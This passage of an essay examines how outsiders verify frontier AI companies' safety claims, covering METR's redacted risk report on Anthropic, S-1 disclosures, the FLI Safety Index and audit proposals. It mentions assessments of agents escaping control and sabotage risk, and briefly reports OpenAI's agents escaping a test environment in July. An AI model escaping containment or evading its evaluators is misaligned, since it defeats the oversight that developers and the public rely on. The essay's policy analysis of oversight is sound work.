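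Redaction had mattered less in METR's earlier work. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control. METR wrote that, except where it said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In the autumn, Anthropic gave METR more sensitive data, including details of training runs and forecasts for a future model, so METR could learn more but pass on a smaller share of it.

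Anthropic says the material it removed could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason, since a report about the dangers of faster AI research shouldn't show competitors how to achieve it. But the material is also commercially valuable, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage for safety or for profit. METR can help by judging the redactions as well as the evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

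In late November a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report (White, 2026). White conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers who trusted METR more than Anthropic have still gained something, because they now have to take METR's word rather than Anthropic's.

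A legislature can compel a company to hand over evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report and anything else the company knows about the subject. Lawmakers could read this evidence in private and check METR's conclusions without publishing Anthropic's methods.

### Statements to investors

Anthropic has also described the same threshold in its S-1, the registration statement a company must file to sell shares to the American public for the first time. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company if the S-1 contains a materially false or misleading statement, even if it was an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

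According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its S-1 in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. The company said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The RSP allows either basis. This explains how Anthropic could conclude in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model itself had not crossed the threshold.

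METR's report may have prompted the change, or Anthropic's lawyers may have been revising the passage anyway. The lawyers had good reason to revise it, since a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a future possibility. The amended statement may also move Anthropic closer to the outside review that the RSP requires for some heavily redacted Risk Reports.

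Liability doesn't make every statement in an S-1 informative. Investors usually sue over bad news that a company left out, so lawyers list every risk they can think of, and careful and careless companies end up with similar lists. A forecast is also harder to challenge than a statement of fact, because a sincere opinion doesn't count as a false statement just because it turns out wrong. Accelerating research alarms regulators but may attract investors, who could see it as a lead over competitors, so Anthropic's admission in the S-1 is weaker evidence of candor than one that could only have hurt the share price.

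### Grades from public documents

Raters work without any of this access. The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known set of grades, the AI Safety Index. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff used public documents and a questionnaire to collect evidence on nine companies, stopping on June 3. They collected it under 37 headings, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

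The Index can measure what companies publish and how good their stated plans are, and it can record some conduct, such as lawsuits and broken promises. It is much weaker on what happens inside a company. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. In July, its agents escaped from one of those tests. OpenAI may still test more thoroughly than its competitors, so the grade wasn't necessarily wrong, but nobody could have judged from published documents how well OpenAI isolated its test environment.

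The five companies that answered the questionnaire took the top five places. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the experts more to credit. For xAI, which did not answer, the Index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", which does not show that xAI has none. The experts treat silence as a bad sign, as Milgrom's skeptical buyers do, and that gives companies a reason to disclose. As with the Transparency Index, a company can also raise its grade just by publishing more. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework.

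Some headings measure agreement with the institute. Companies can earn credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement it organized in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute campaigns for limits on AI. Readers who share its aims may find these headings useful, but a hospital choosing a model would probably want a grade without them. The Index lists its evidence, so a buyer could remove those headings and look at the rest. However, the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so the buyer couldn't see how far the experts disagreed.

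### Proposals for better checking

A modest proposal is to make evaluators disclose more about their own work. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest that every evaluation report should state who did the work, what they tested and how, what access they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed the results. They scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points and on how well each explained its assumptions, limits and choices. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information), the average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on explaining their limits (1.30) and lowest on explaining how the company chose and paid the evaluators (0.15), which 17 of the 20 left out entirely.

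Many of those reports came from developers, who may have thought it too obvious to mention who chose and paid the evaluators. The scores also measure only how fully a report describes the work, so a bad evaluation could score well if its report described it fully. But the Gujarat results suggest that who chose and paid the evaluators is among the first things a reader should want to know.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how deeply an auditor looked. At the first level, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to this second level. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception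 by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading developers in the near future.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is. At the fourth level, an auditor could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. A company that advertised "Level 2 assurance" could therefore create the same halo as an organic label, unless it had to publish the auditor's conclusion next to the number.

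Brundage and colleagues would also create an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would serve some of the same purpose as the repeat visits in Gujarat. Several co-authors stand to benefit from the proposal because they work at organizations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. That is no reason to reject it, but a legislature should hear from people without that interest about how much auditing is enough.

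California has taken a different approach. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report intended to help California implement the law, treats it as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Much of the verification has yet to be built. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that it hears about enough serious incidents.

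Regulators can receive information that companies shouldn't publish. SB 53 already requires developers to submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange such reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. States wouldn't each have to build their own system, and those with few AI specialists could learn from those with more. But the public can't see whether a regulator has read a confidential report, and even a candid report is useless if nobody at the agency has the time or skill to question it.

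### Costs, independence and security

The staff time needed is small for a large developer. METR's assessment took about half a person-year, and Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will take about two. Expertise is scarcer, because developers want to hire the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them. Two people who wrote the Carnegie report have since moved, one to Anthropic and the other to the California office that receives confidential reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, a member of the report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an auditor who hopes to work for a company may judge it less strictly. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for moves in both directions between auditors and developers.

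Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models earlier this year and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI now reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the companies' own computers. This also lets the companies see more of what the evaluators are doing, which an inspector looking for deception would not want.

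None of these safeguards helps if the auditor has nothing definite to check. An organic inspector can ask whether a farmer used a banned pesticide in the past three years. An AI auditor asked to verify that a developer applied "appropriate" safeguards can only confirm that the developer considered them appropriate, and readers would learn very little from a certificate issued on that basis.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a broader version of this objection. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that someone could prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Cotra thinks outside evaluators are valuable but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

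Brundage and colleagues answer part of this by asking auditors to set their own criteria instead of just confirming the company's claims. An expert can find a serious fault without a written standard, as METR did when it criticized the survey in Anthropic's February report. But if each auditor sets its own criteria, a developer can look for a lenient one, and readers who can't tell which auditors are lenient will have to assume the worst, as with the unknown labels in Harbaugh and colleagues' model.

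Cotra proposes making the evidence about risk public so that researchers can argue over it and develop better standards. This conflicts with Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's report. Showing regulators the full report in confidence would make METR easier to check, but most researchers who might develop a better test would still not see the evidence.
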